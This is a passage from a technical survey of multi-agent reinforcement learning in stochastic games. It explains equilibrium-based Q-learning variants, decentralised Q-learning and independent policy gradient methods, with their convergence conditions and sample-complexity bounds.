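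The exploration rate makes long runs necessary, even with only three states. If play divides evenly between the states and a player has nearly settled on one action in each, it tries each of the other actions only about 2,200 times per state in ten million rounds. A smaller $\theta$ would improve the final accuracy but make those trials even rarer.

Both theorems also assume that the game can move from any state to any other in a single round, whatever the players do. This assumption is stronger than the conditions for decentralised Q-learning, and the two-state example violates it. Donmez and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough in zero-sum games but leave the shared-payoff case open.

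They prove no rate of convergence for the gap in either class. The $\varepsilon^{-8}$ bound is for a different algorithm and relies on the zero-sum structure, specifically the cancelling payoffs and the contraction in Shapley's iteration, neither of which is available with a shared payoff. A general polynomial bound for this rule also looks doubtful with shared payoffs, because its policies follow the same best-response flow as fictitious play, which can be exponentially slow in that setting.

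## What happens when every player runs Q-learning?

The payoff-based rules of the previous section smooth the players' choices or slow some of their updates so that players can learn alongside one another. Researchers in the 1990s started with plain Q-learning. Some changed its target to account for the other players, while others had every player run the rule unchanged, as if no one else were playing.

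### Putting an equilibrium in place of the maximum

A single player's Q-learning values the next state at $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the most the player can get there by its own choice. In a stochastic game, the worth of a state also depends on what the others will do in it. The coordinated methods therefore keep one entry for every joint action $a$. After the players take $a$ in $s$ and arrive in $s'$, player $i$ updates

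$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow Q^i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r^i + \gamma\,V^i(s') - Q^i(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $V^i(s')$ is the player's payoff in some solution of the auxiliary game at $s'$. The methods differ in the solution they use and in what it requires the player to know.

| Method | $V^i(s')$ | What player $i$ must know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | The most it can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does | The opponent's actions, and that the game is zero-sum |
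| Nash-Q | Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium | Everyone's actions and payoffs, and which equilibrium everyone selects |
| Friend-Q | Its highest payoff over all joint actions | The others' actions, and that they are friends |
| Foe-Q | The same as in minimax-Q | The others' actions, and that they are foes |
| Correlated-Q | Its payoff in a correlated equilibrium | The same as in Nash-Q |

Littman proposed minimax-Q in 1994. It is Shapley's value iteration run on sampled payoffs and transitions, and it converges for the same reason. Littman tested it on a simplified soccer game played on a small grid. After training, he froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it. The policies learned by ordinary Q-learning lost every game, because they were deterministic and the new opponent could predict them. The minimax-Q policies won more than a third of their games.

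The minimax policy is safe, but it can earn less than other policies against weak opponents. In the two-state example, player 1 earns 0.877 with the minimax policy even when the opponent always picks action 1 in state 1. An ordinary Q-learner would learn that it can earn 1.333 against this opponent.

Hu and Wellman developed Nash-Q for general-sum games. Each player maintains a Q-function for every player, computes a Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game, and uses its payoff in that equilibrium as the value of the state. Shapley's argument no longer works, because a Nash payoff can jump when the payoff table barely changes. Suppose player 1 earns 1 from its first action and 1.01 from its second. Player 2 has no choice of action, and earns 10 if player 1 picks the first action and 0 if player 1 picks the second. Adding 0.02 to player 1's payoff for the first action raises player 2's equilibrium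 payoff from 0 to 10.

Hu and Wellman's 2003 convergence theorem excludes such jumps by assumption. It requires either that every auxiliary game that comes up during learning has a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or that every one has an equilibrium at which no player loses when others deviate. The players must also use that joint action or equilibrium in every update. Many ordinary games meet neither condition. For example, suppose two players want to meet but prefer different places. Meeting at A gives them payoffs of 2 and 1, meeting at B gives them 1 and 2, and failing to meet gives both 0. No joint action is best for both, and at each equilibrium one player's deviation can hurt the other.

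The condition is even harder to meet because it applies to the players' estimates at every stage, not just to the final payoffs. Hu and Wellman's own tests on two grid games violated it. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

In 2001 Littman proposed friend-or-foe Q, which always converges and does not require the other players' payoffs. Someone has to tell the player in advance whether each of the others is a friend or a foe, and the values the player learns may not belong to any equilibrium. In the meeting game, two friend-Q players each expect 2, go to their own favourite place, and earn nothing.

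Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q (2003) replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one, which a linear program can find. Auxiliary games usually have many correlated equilibria, so the players must agree on a rule for choosing one, such as the highest total payoff. The method converged in a set of test games, but Greenwald and Hall did not prove that it converges in general. All these methods have the players solve games as they learn, and most require them to agree on a solution. Ozdaglar and colleagues regard most such procedures as ways to compute an equilibrium and doubt that self-interested players would adopt them.

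### When Q-values do not determine the policy

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) showed that better equilibrium selection cannot fix this approach in general. In their example, only player 1 chooses in state 1 and only player 2 chooses in state 2. Each can stay in the current state or move to the other. The discount factor is 3/4. The last two columns give the Q-values at the only stationary equilibrium.

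| Choice | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Q-value for player 1 | Q-value for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| State 1: player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| State 2: player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| State 2: player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

At this equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's probability makes the other indifferent between sending and not sending.

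If we add 0.25 to player 1's payoff when player 1 sends in state 1 and when player 2 keeps in state 2, the equilibrium changes. Player 2 now sends with probability 1/2, and state 2 is worth 5 to player 1 instead of 5.33, but all eight Q-values stay the same. A player who knew both players' complete and correct Q-functions could not tell whether player 2 should send with probability 5/12 or 1/2. Individual Q-learners face the same problem with the values of their own actions, but here even the full joint tables are not enough. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this class, there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

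Only one player chooses in each state, so Nash-Q and correlated-Q would both take that player's better action. When value iteration starts from zero, the players' choices repeat in a cycle of five from the second step on. With player 1's choice first, the cycle is send and keep, send and send, keep and send, and then keep and keep twice. Zinkevich and colleagues interpret such a loop as a "cyclic equilibrium", in which the players follow the policies in rotation and neither gains by deviating. They proved that value iteration finds one in this class of games. Such an equilibrium is not stationary, so the players have to keep a shared count of the rounds to play it.

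### Players who ignore one another

If every player runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions, no player needs to observe the others' actions, compute an equilibrium or agree on one. The early evidence is mixed. Ozdaglar and colleagues cite Tan's 1993 experiments and a 1998 paper by Claus and Boutilier as negative results. In Tan's experiments, simulated hunters chased prey on a ten-by-ten grid. When it took two hunters to catch the prey, those who shared information ended up doing much better than those who learned separately, although they sometimes learned more slowly at first. Tan measured how well they hunted, which is only weak evidence of whether their policies settled.

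Claus and Boutilier studied repeated games in which two players share a payoff. In one of them, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 picks 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both players still choose almost at random, action 3 has the highest average payoff for each, so they begin at (3,3) and earn 5. Player 1 then discovers that action 2 yields 6, after which player 2 discovers that action 2 yields 7. They stay there because a player who tries action 1 alone loses 30. Q-learning reaches an equilibrium in this case, but not the one that yields 11. Claus and Boutilier argued that learners of this kind would generally settle on some equilibrium if their exploration decreased in the right way, so their work is better evidence that Q-learning can lead to poor outcomes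 than that it fails to converge.

Clearer evidence of non-convergence comes from games with partly conflicting interests. Leslie and Collins found persistent oscillation in Shapley's three-action game, described in the previous section. In 2010 Wunder, Littman and Babes classified the behaviour of Q-learners in repeated two-player, two-action games. Each player usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but chooses at random at a small, fixed rate. They found two kinds of game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma in which, from some starting values, the players earn more on average than at the equilibrium.

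Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Cooperating players occasionally try defection, get 5, and eventually switch. Once both defect, their estimates for defection fall quickly towards 1 because they update them in almost every round. Their estimates for cooperation change only when they experiment and may still be near 3, so the players can return to cooperating. The delay in updating unused actions thus keeps them away from the equilibrium and, in this game, makes them better off.

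Adjusting Q-learning's constants is unlikely to make it converge in every game. D'Andrea and Light (2026) reach a similar conclusion about standard decentralised methods in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because stationary equilibria are hard to compute.

### Learning while the others hold still

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) have all players change policy only at agreed times. Between those times, in periods they call exploration phases, the other players' policies stay fixed, so each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process and Q-learning works as it does for a single player.

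Each player starts a phase with a deterministic stationary policy and follows it, except that with a small probability $\rho$ it picks a random action. During the phase, it runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions. At the end, it lists the deterministic policies whose action in every state has an estimated Q-value within $\delta$ of the best. If its current policy is on the list, the player keeps it. Otherwise, the player keeps it with probability $\lambda$, called inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability $1-\lambda$. Before the next phase, the player resets its Q-values if they have left a fixed range.

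Inertia keeps the players from endlessly switching at the same time. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't, and they start mismatched. Without inertia, both would keep switching and never match. With inertia of 1/2, each keeps its current action with probability 1/2, so there is a 1/2 chance each time that exactly one of them switches and they match.

The method converges in weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if the players can start from any combination of deterministic stationary policies and reach an equilibrium in such policies by switching one at a time, each to a best response that improves on its current policy. Cycles may exist as long as every cycle has a way out. Games with a shared payoff are weakly acyclic, and so are Markov potential games with finitely many states, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes. The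 two-state matching example is not, because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

If the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired in all sufficiently late phases. If the phases grow fast enough, the policies converge with probability 1. Some sequence of joint actions must lead from any state to any other, and $\rho$ and $\delta$ must lie below thresholds that depend on the game. The players don't see one another's actions and need not know that others exist, but they must share a clock. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* analyses a version without agreed phases. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* removes the threshold on $\rho$. Its players estimate the value of the partly random policy they will keep using, instead of the value of a best response without experiments. They also move only part of the way towards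 each new estimate. In weakly acyclic games, they then reach an equilibrium among such policies at any fixed exploration rate, if the phases are long enough.

Players can still converge to a poor equilibrium, as in the game of Claus and Boutilier. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the original method does not guarantee the highest shared payoff and develops a version that does.

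### How long the phases have to be

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of rounds this takes, which depends on the length of each phase and the number of phases.

With $N$ players, at most $A$ actions each, and any state within $H$ rounds of any other under suitable actions, the required phase length grows at least as fast as

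$$\left(\frac{A}{\rho}\right)^{NH+1}.$$

The required phase length is exponential in the number of players. Part of this is unavoidable. Suppose play reaches some state only if five players, who each have two actions and choose at random with probability 0.1, all take their unusual action in the same round. Each does so with probability 0.05, so it happens about once in 3.2 million rounds, and no player can learn about that state faster than that. Phases must also be longer when two actions are nearly equally good, because the players have to tell them apart. The permitted rate $\rho$ also depends on the difference in value between the actions, which the players don't know.

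The number of phases depends on the chance that the players follow a path to equilibrium. If the longest such path has $L$ switches, Gao and colleagues bound this chance from below by

$$\hat p = \Big(\min_j\ \frac{1-\lambda^j}{|\Pi^j|}\prod_{i\ne j}\lambda^i\Big)^{L},$$

where $|\Pi^j|$ is the number of deterministic policies player $j$ has. Two players with two actions in each of five states have 32 policies each. With inertia 1/2 and $L=3$, $\hat p$ is about one in two million, and the theorem then asks for roughly $10^{14}$ phases to be at equilibrium with probability 0.9.

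Much of that number comes from the bound and not from the method, because the bound allows for all 32 policies being equally good responses. If best responses are unique, the probability that one player switches correctly while the other stays put is 1/4, and the probability of all three switches is 1/64. Players who identified their best responses without error would then need only about 440 phases. Gao and colleagues also ran the method on a grid where one player moves a marker vertically, the other moves it horizontally, and each receives a penalty of 1 per step until they reach a goal. The players were more likely to end at an equilibrium when the phases were longer and when there were more of them.

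### Searching for an equilibrium when unsatisfied

Most general-sum games are not weakly acyclic. Best responses can then cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium, and many games have no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, therefore relax the rule for players who are not best-responding. A player who is best-responding, or nearly so, still keeps its policy, but an unsatisfied player may switch to any policy, even a worse one. A sequence of policies that obeys this rule is a satisficing path.

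The two-state example shows why the extra freedom helps. Suppose both players always pick action 1 in state 1. Player 1 is satisfied and player 2 is not. If player 2 moved straight to its equilibrium mix of 0.562, player 1 would be indifferent between its actions and would stay with action 1, leaving the two short of equilibrium. But if player 2 mixes evenly, player 1 becomes unsatisfied because it would do better with action 2 (1.000 against 0.875). Player 2 is also unsatisfied, since it would do best by always picking action 2. Both can now change, so a joint switch to the equilibrium is allowed.

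Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that such paths exist from every starting point in all two-player stochastic games, and in symmetric games with any number of players. In a symmetric game, exchanging the players' actions exchanges their payoffs in the same way and leaves the transitions unchanged. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to every finite one-shot game. The proof builds a path by increasing the number of unsatisfied players at each step. If everyone becomes unsatisfied, they can all jump to an equilibrium. If no switch can make another player unsatisfied, the unsatisfied players move to an equilibrium among themselves, and a continuity argument shows that the others remain satisfied. With $n$ players, the path visits at most $n$ policy profiles. The proof requires payoffs to be linear in each player's probabilities, which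 they are not in stochastic games. The paper left open the case of three or more players with several states.

These results show only that a path to equilibrium exists. The analyst who constructs the path already knows the equilibrium, whereas learners would have to find it by chance. For symmetric games, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel give a learning method that combines exploration phases with random search over a finite grid of mixed policies. It reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but the number of policies to search can be enormous. A player with two actions in each of ten states, rounding its probabilities to multiples of 0.05, has nearly 17 trillion policies to choose from.

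Random search is more practical if the players need only consider deterministic policies. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, give an example of a one-shot game in which each player has three actions. If both players choose action 1, each earns 9, and if only one does, both earn 0. If both choose from actions 2 and 3, player 1 earns 2 when their actions match and 1 when they differ, and player 2 earns the reverse. Players who start from actions 2 and 3 and keep switching to best responses will cycle forever. But if the unsatisfied player tries action 1, both earn 0, and the other player's best response is then also action 1, which earns them 9 each.

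In a two-player game with a deterministic equilibrium, such a path always exists if at least one player would get a strictly lower payoff by deviating from that equilibrium. If both players have alternatives that give them the same payoff, the equilibrium may be unreachable. The result also holds for stochastic games if one treats each deterministic stationary policy as an action, and a version of Arslan and Yüksel's method then converges.

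### Optimistic exploration in zero-sum self-play

Two-player zero-sum games allow much better guarantees if the players learn together. Bai and Jin (2020) adapted an idea from single-agent learning, where a player adds a bonus to its estimate for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the player gathers data, so the player explores where it is uncertain and then stops. Their setting is episodic, with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players.

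When two players have opposed interests, optimism means overestimating player 1's payoffs for player 1 and underestimating them for player 2. The algorithm therefore keeps an upper table $Q^+$ and a lower table $Q^-$ of player 1's payoffs, computed backwards from the last step by adding or subtracting the bonus. Player 1 acts on the upper table and player 2 on the lower one. Because the players use different tables, their game is no longer zero-sum. Bai and Jin's first algorithm had to find a Nash equilibrium of this general-sum game, which is PPAD-hard. Xie, Chen, Wang and Yang (2020) instead used a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which is easy to compute.

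The reason a CCE is enough is short. Let $\mu$ be a CCE of the auxiliary game at some state, in which player 1 wants a high $Q^+$ and player 2 wants a low $Q^-$, and let $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$ be the players' separate parts of it. By definition, neither gains by committing to one action:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q^+] \ \ge\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mu^2}[Q^+(a,b)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[Q^-] \ \le\ \min_{b}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu^1}[Q^-(a,b)].$$

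The left-hand sides are the new upper and lower values of the state. With high probability, the upper value is at least what a best response can earn against $\mu^2$, and the lower value is at most what $\mu^1$ guarantees. Their difference therefore bounds the duality gap of the separate policies and shrinks as the bonuses shrink.

Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin (2021) refined the method into optimistic Nash value iteration, which finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than about $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about $\min(A,B)$. V-learning, which needs less coordination, has a bound of $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$, which is lower than that of Nash value iteration only if both players have more than $H^2$ actions. In 2022, Li, Chi, Wei and Chen matched the lower bound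 up to logarithmic factors, but for learners with a simulator that can sample any state and actions on request.

Unlike those of Gao and colleagues, these bounds are polynomial in all the parameters, because one procedure controls both players while they learn. The procedure has access to every joint action, keeps both tables, and draws the joint actions from the CCE, so players who ran it separately would need a shared source of random numbers. After learning, the players don't need to coordinate, because each receives its own policy, which depends only on the state and the step.

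## When does independent policy gradient reach an equilibrium?

Independent policy gradient does without a central procedure: each player simply follows the slope of its own payoff. Let $V^i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s expected discounted payoff when the players use the policies $\pi$ and the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution. Each player repeatedly updates

$$\pi^i \leftarrow \text{Proj}\big(\pi^i + \eta\,\nabla_{\pi^i}V^i(\pi)\big),$$

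where $\eta$ is the step size and Proj returns the nearest valid set of probabilities. The slope for one action in one state is

$$\frac{\partial V^i}{\partial \pi^i(a\mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_\pi(s)\,q^i_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in state $s$, and $q^i_\pi$ is player $i$'s local Q-function when everyone follows $\pi$.

A player can estimate this slope without knowing the game. It plays one run and multiplies its total payoff by the sum of the gradients of the log probabilities of the actions it took. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy when some probabilities are close to zero, so players usually keep a small chance of picking an action at random.

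### Why a policy with no uphill direction is a best response

The formula for the slope shows why following the gradient failed in the earlier stopping example. Once the player always stops in state 1, it never reaches state 2, so $d_\pi(s)=0$ there and the slope with respect to its policy in state 2 is zero.

The trouble disappears if play visits every state. Let $g(s)\ge 0$ be the difference between the best entry of $q^i_\pi(s,\cdot)$ and the value of state $s$ under the current policy. If player $i$ switches from $\pi^i$ to any other policy and the others stay put, its gain is at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\,g(s)$, where $\pi'$ is the new profile. Replacing $d_{\pi'}$ by $d_\pi$ costs at most the largest ratio between them:

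$$V^i(\pi') - V^i(\pi) \;\le\; \max_s\frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,g(s).$$

This inequality is the gradient-domination property. Its last factor is the largest first-order increase in payoff the player could get by moving towards another policy. If no move gives a first-order increase, the right-hand side is zero and the player is already best-responding.

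If the stopping game starts in state 2 a tenth of the time, the slope for claiming is at least 0.3 whatever the player does in state 1. The player therefore learns to claim, and after that continuing has a higher payoff than stopping. The ratio in the inequality can be as high as 20 in this case. Such ratios, called distribution mismatch coefficients, appear in bounds on learning time and grow when some states are hard to reach.

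*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) applies the property to each player in turn. If play visits every state under all policies, the profiles at which no player has an uphill direction are exactly the stationary Nash equilibria. This holds for general-sum games too, but it only identifies where gradient steps can stop. Because the players climb different functions, their joint steps need not increase any single function and can cycle forever. The paper proves convergence only near a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse. With two players, two states, two actions each and a discount factor of 0.9, the radius within which convergence is guaranteed is $\Delta/128{,}000$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest loss from a wrong action, weighted by how often play visits the state.

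### Zero-sum games with a fast and a slow player

In the matching game of state 1, without the move to state 2, gradient steps circle the equilibrium, where both players mix evenly. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick action 1. The slope of player 1's payoff in $x$ is $2y-1$, and the slope of player 2's payoff in $y$ is $1-2x$. If both use step size $\eta$, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$ per round, about 2% at $\eta=0.1$, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The average of their policies still approaches the equilibrium, but the proof relies on payoffs being linear in each player's probabilities.

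If player 2 takes steps 10,000 times larger than player 1's, it corrects any imbalance long before player 1 has moved far. After an initial phase, $x$ stays within about 0.005 of one half, which is player 1's equilibrium policy, while $y$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1 and never settles at player 2's equilibrium policy.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that independent policy gradient works when one player takes much larger steps than the other, in all two-player zero-sum stochastic games that stop with at least some fixed probability after every round. Each player sees the state, its own action and the payoff, and keeps its policy fixed during an episode. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect follows the slope of its worst-case payoff. By gradient domination,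 a policy where this slope is nearly zero is nearly optimal. For a target accuracy $\epsilon$, the slow player's steps are of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's of order $\epsilon^{6}$. Ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 32,000 times larger at $\epsilon=0.1$.

The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, in the numbers of states and actions, and in a mismatch coefficient. The guarantee covers the slow player's policies on average over the episodes, so a policy from an episode picked at random loses at most $\epsilon$, in expectation, against the worst opponent. The guarantee does not cover the final episode. Averaging the policies is not a substitute for picking one at random, because payoffs are not concave. To obtain good policies for both sides, the players can run the method again with their roles exchanged.

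The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, so the method requires some coordination. In simulations, Daskalakis and colleagues found that a gradient method with a look-ahead step converged when both players learned at the same speed, but they had no proof of this, even for games with one state where the players' actions determine the chance that the game stops.

### Markov potential games

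Gradient steps cannot circle if all players climb the same hill. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function $\Phi_s$ of the policies, for each starting state $s$, such that

$$V^i_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) = \Phi_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$$

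for every player and every change of its policy. Games with a shared payoff qualify, with the payoff itself as the potential. So does a game in which commuters choose a road each morning and the weather, which they cannot affect, sets the capacity of each road. The commuters' one-shot game has a potential on every kind of day, and the discounted sum of these daily potentials tracks each commuter's gain.

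A potential at every state is not enough when actions move the state. In one example from Leonardos and colleagues, player A receives 2 in state 0 and player B receives 2 in state 1, whatever they do. Play stays in the current state if their actions match and switches if they differ. Each state taken alone has a trivial potential, because nobody's action affects the payoffs. But in state 0, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so the players are really playing matching pennies over where to go next. This game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, whereas every Markov potential game has one. (Starting from a maximum of $\Phi$, one can replace each player's policy in turn by a deterministic best response, and $\Phi$ stays at its maximum.)

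Even players with similar preferences over states may lack an exact potential. Take the meeting game of the previous section, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the players go to A, the place that player 1 prefers. Their payoffs differ by $p+q-1$, which splits into a part that depends on player 1 and a part that depends on player 2. A two-player game has a potential exactly when the difference splits in this way. Now suppose that the players meet again if both chose A, and that otherwise the game is over. The difference becomes

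$$\frac{p+q-1}{1-\gamma pq},$$

which does not split, because each player's choice also affects how long they both stay in the game.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state where the players have opposed payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues describe an example where, in the next state, each player receives the other's previous payoff, scaled up to offset the discount, so both earn the same discounted total over the two rounds.

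### Rates in Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, each player's slope equals the slope of $\Phi$ in that player's policy. The players' separate updates therefore add up to one gradient step on $\Phi$, although none of them needs to know $\Phi$ or see the others' actions. With a small enough step size, each step raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, some step must eventually be short. At that point $\Phi$ has little upward slope in any direction the players can move, so by gradient domination they are near an equilibrium.

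Leonardos and colleagues turn this into a bound. With $n$ players, $S$ states, at most $A$ actions each and exact slopes, some profile among the first

$$T \;\propto\; \frac{n\,D^2\,S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2}$$

is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where $D$ is the mismatch coefficient. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by at least 100,000. If the players estimate slopes from sampled runs, the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ rises from 2 to 6, so halving the gap takes 64 times as many runs.

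*Gradient play in stochastic games* obtains the same two exponents. With exact gradients, its bound grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, while a central learner's bound grows with the product. For ten players with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million. But the central learner finds the best joint policy, while the separate players are guaranteed only to reach an equilibrium. In the sampled version, the players hold their policies fixed for long phases, as in Arslan and Yüksel's Q-learning. The length of each phase grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ and the number of phases as $1/\epsilon^2$, so the total number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^6$.

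Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, change the update itself. The factor $d_\pi(s)$ in the slope makes learning slow in states that play rarely visits, so they drop it and move each state's probabilities directly along the local Q-function. They measure progress by the Nash regret,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\Big(\max_{\tilde\pi^i}V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi_t^{-i}) - V^i(\pi_t)\Big).$$

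Nash regret, unlike external regret, compares a player's policy with the best response to the other players' current policies. Low Nash regret therefore means that most of the policy profiles used were themselves near equilibrium. For example, if Nash regret is 0.01, at most a tenth of the profiles let some player gain more than 0.1 by switching policies.

Ding and colleagues bound the Nash regret by a multiple of $T^{-1/2}$, or by a multiple of $T^{-1/4}$ that depends less on the mismatch coefficient. Neither bound has to grow with the number of states, so the method can use linear approximations of the Q-function in very large games. With these approximations, it needs about $1/\epsilon^5$ samples. They also show that the same optimistic gradient method converges in both zero-sum and shared-payoff two-player games.

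In practice, independent policy gradient can converge with step sizes far larger than those in the theorems. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight players who choose among four places and earn more when others choose the same place. If more than four crowd into one place, everyone's payoff drops until the players spread out evenly. With steps several thousand times larger than their theorem allows, the players learned the expected equilibrium in all ten runs, but with steps another ten times larger they did not converge consistently. Because the players' actions change the state, having a potential at each state does not guarantee that the theorem covers this game.

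In all these sampled methods, the players hold their policies fixed while they collect data. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) removes this requirement. Each player updates a local Q-function quickly and moves its policy slowly towards the best response to it, which also increases the potential function. The policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria, but the paper does not establish a convergence rate.

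### Games that only nearly have a potential

An exact potential is a demanding requirement, and most games fail it. Guo and colleagues, whose work Etesami summarises in a paper discussed below, therefore introduced Markov α-potential games. In these, the change in a player's payoff and the change in $\Phi$ may differ by up to $\alpha$. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, tie the permitted difference to the size of the policy change:

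$$\Big|\big(\Phi_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\big)-\big(V^i_s(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i_s(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\big)\Big|\le\kappa\,\|\tilde\pi^i-\pi^i\|.$$

They call $\Phi$ a near-potential function. Their condition also keeps the slopes of $\Phi$ close to the players' own slopes, which a bound on total changes does not guarantee. A game with parameter $\kappa$ is an α-potential game with $\alpha\le\kappa\sqrt{2S}$, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.1 in a game with 50 states and $\kappa=0.01$.

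Every finite game has a near-potential function, since $\Phi=0$ works with $\kappa=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest payoff. The property is therefore informative only when $\kappa$ is small. In the matching game, the players can take turns deviating and cycle through the four joint actions, with the deviating player gaining 1 each time. Any $\Phi$ returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so its change must differ from the player's gain by at least 1 in at least one step. The smallest possible $\alpha$ is thus 1, which is the most any player can gain, so the framework gives no information about this game.

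Maheshwari and colleagues analyse the same learning rule as the 2022 paper, but in general-sum games where any state can follow any other in one round. The policies converge to the set of profiles whose potential is at least the lowest potential among approximate equilibria, where the approximation error grows with $\kappa$. If $\Phi=0$, that set contains every profile. Even when $\kappa$ is small, the set can include profiles far from equilibrium if some equilibrium has a low potential. Maheshwari and colleagues also show that play ends near a single equilibrium under further conditions, including that the game has finitely many equilibria.

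*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) gives convergence rates. Each player sees only its own realised costs and runs a natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a policy change by the relative change in action probabilities. If the players hold their policies fixed while sampling, the part of the Nash regret that shrinks with the number of rounds $T$ falls as $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If they update in every round, but only at the current state, it falls as $T^{-2/15}$. Halving that part takes about 16 times as many rounds in the first case and 180 times as many in the second.

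These bounds contain no mismatch coefficient, which can be as large as the number of states and appears to the fourth power in Leonardos and colleagues' sampled bound. They do contain terms that never shrink, one each for $\alpha$, any bias in the players' estimates, and how strongly a single player's action can shift the transitions. The guarantee is therefore most useful in games with many players who each have little influence on the state, such as the congestion games Etesami applies it to.

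### Separate states and strongly monotone payoffs

Etesami's other 2026 paper, *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, does not assume a potential. Each player has a private state that only its own actions influence, and the players affect one another only through payoffs. Owners of home batteries fit this description if each controls their own battery's charge level and the price depends on what all of them do. Each player sees only its own state, action and payoff, and maximises its long-run average payoff.

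With stationary policies, the players' private states are independent in the long run. If we describe a player's behaviour by the share of time it spends in each state-action pair, its average payoff is linear in these shares, which removes the difficulty with non-concave payoffs. The shares a player can achieve depend on transition probabilities it does not know, so it estimates these probabilities from counts of its own transitions as it plays.

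Each player's regret per round against the best fixed stationary policy falls as $T^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the record of play approaches a CCE. The bound depends on the sizes of the players' own state spaces, not the joint one. Ten players with four states each have 40 private states between them but over a million joint states. Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard in these games. The players' current policies converge to an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium if the game is also variationally stable, which roughly means that the players' gradients, taken together, always point towards the equilibrium. In the matching game, the gradients point neither towards the equilibrium nor away from it.

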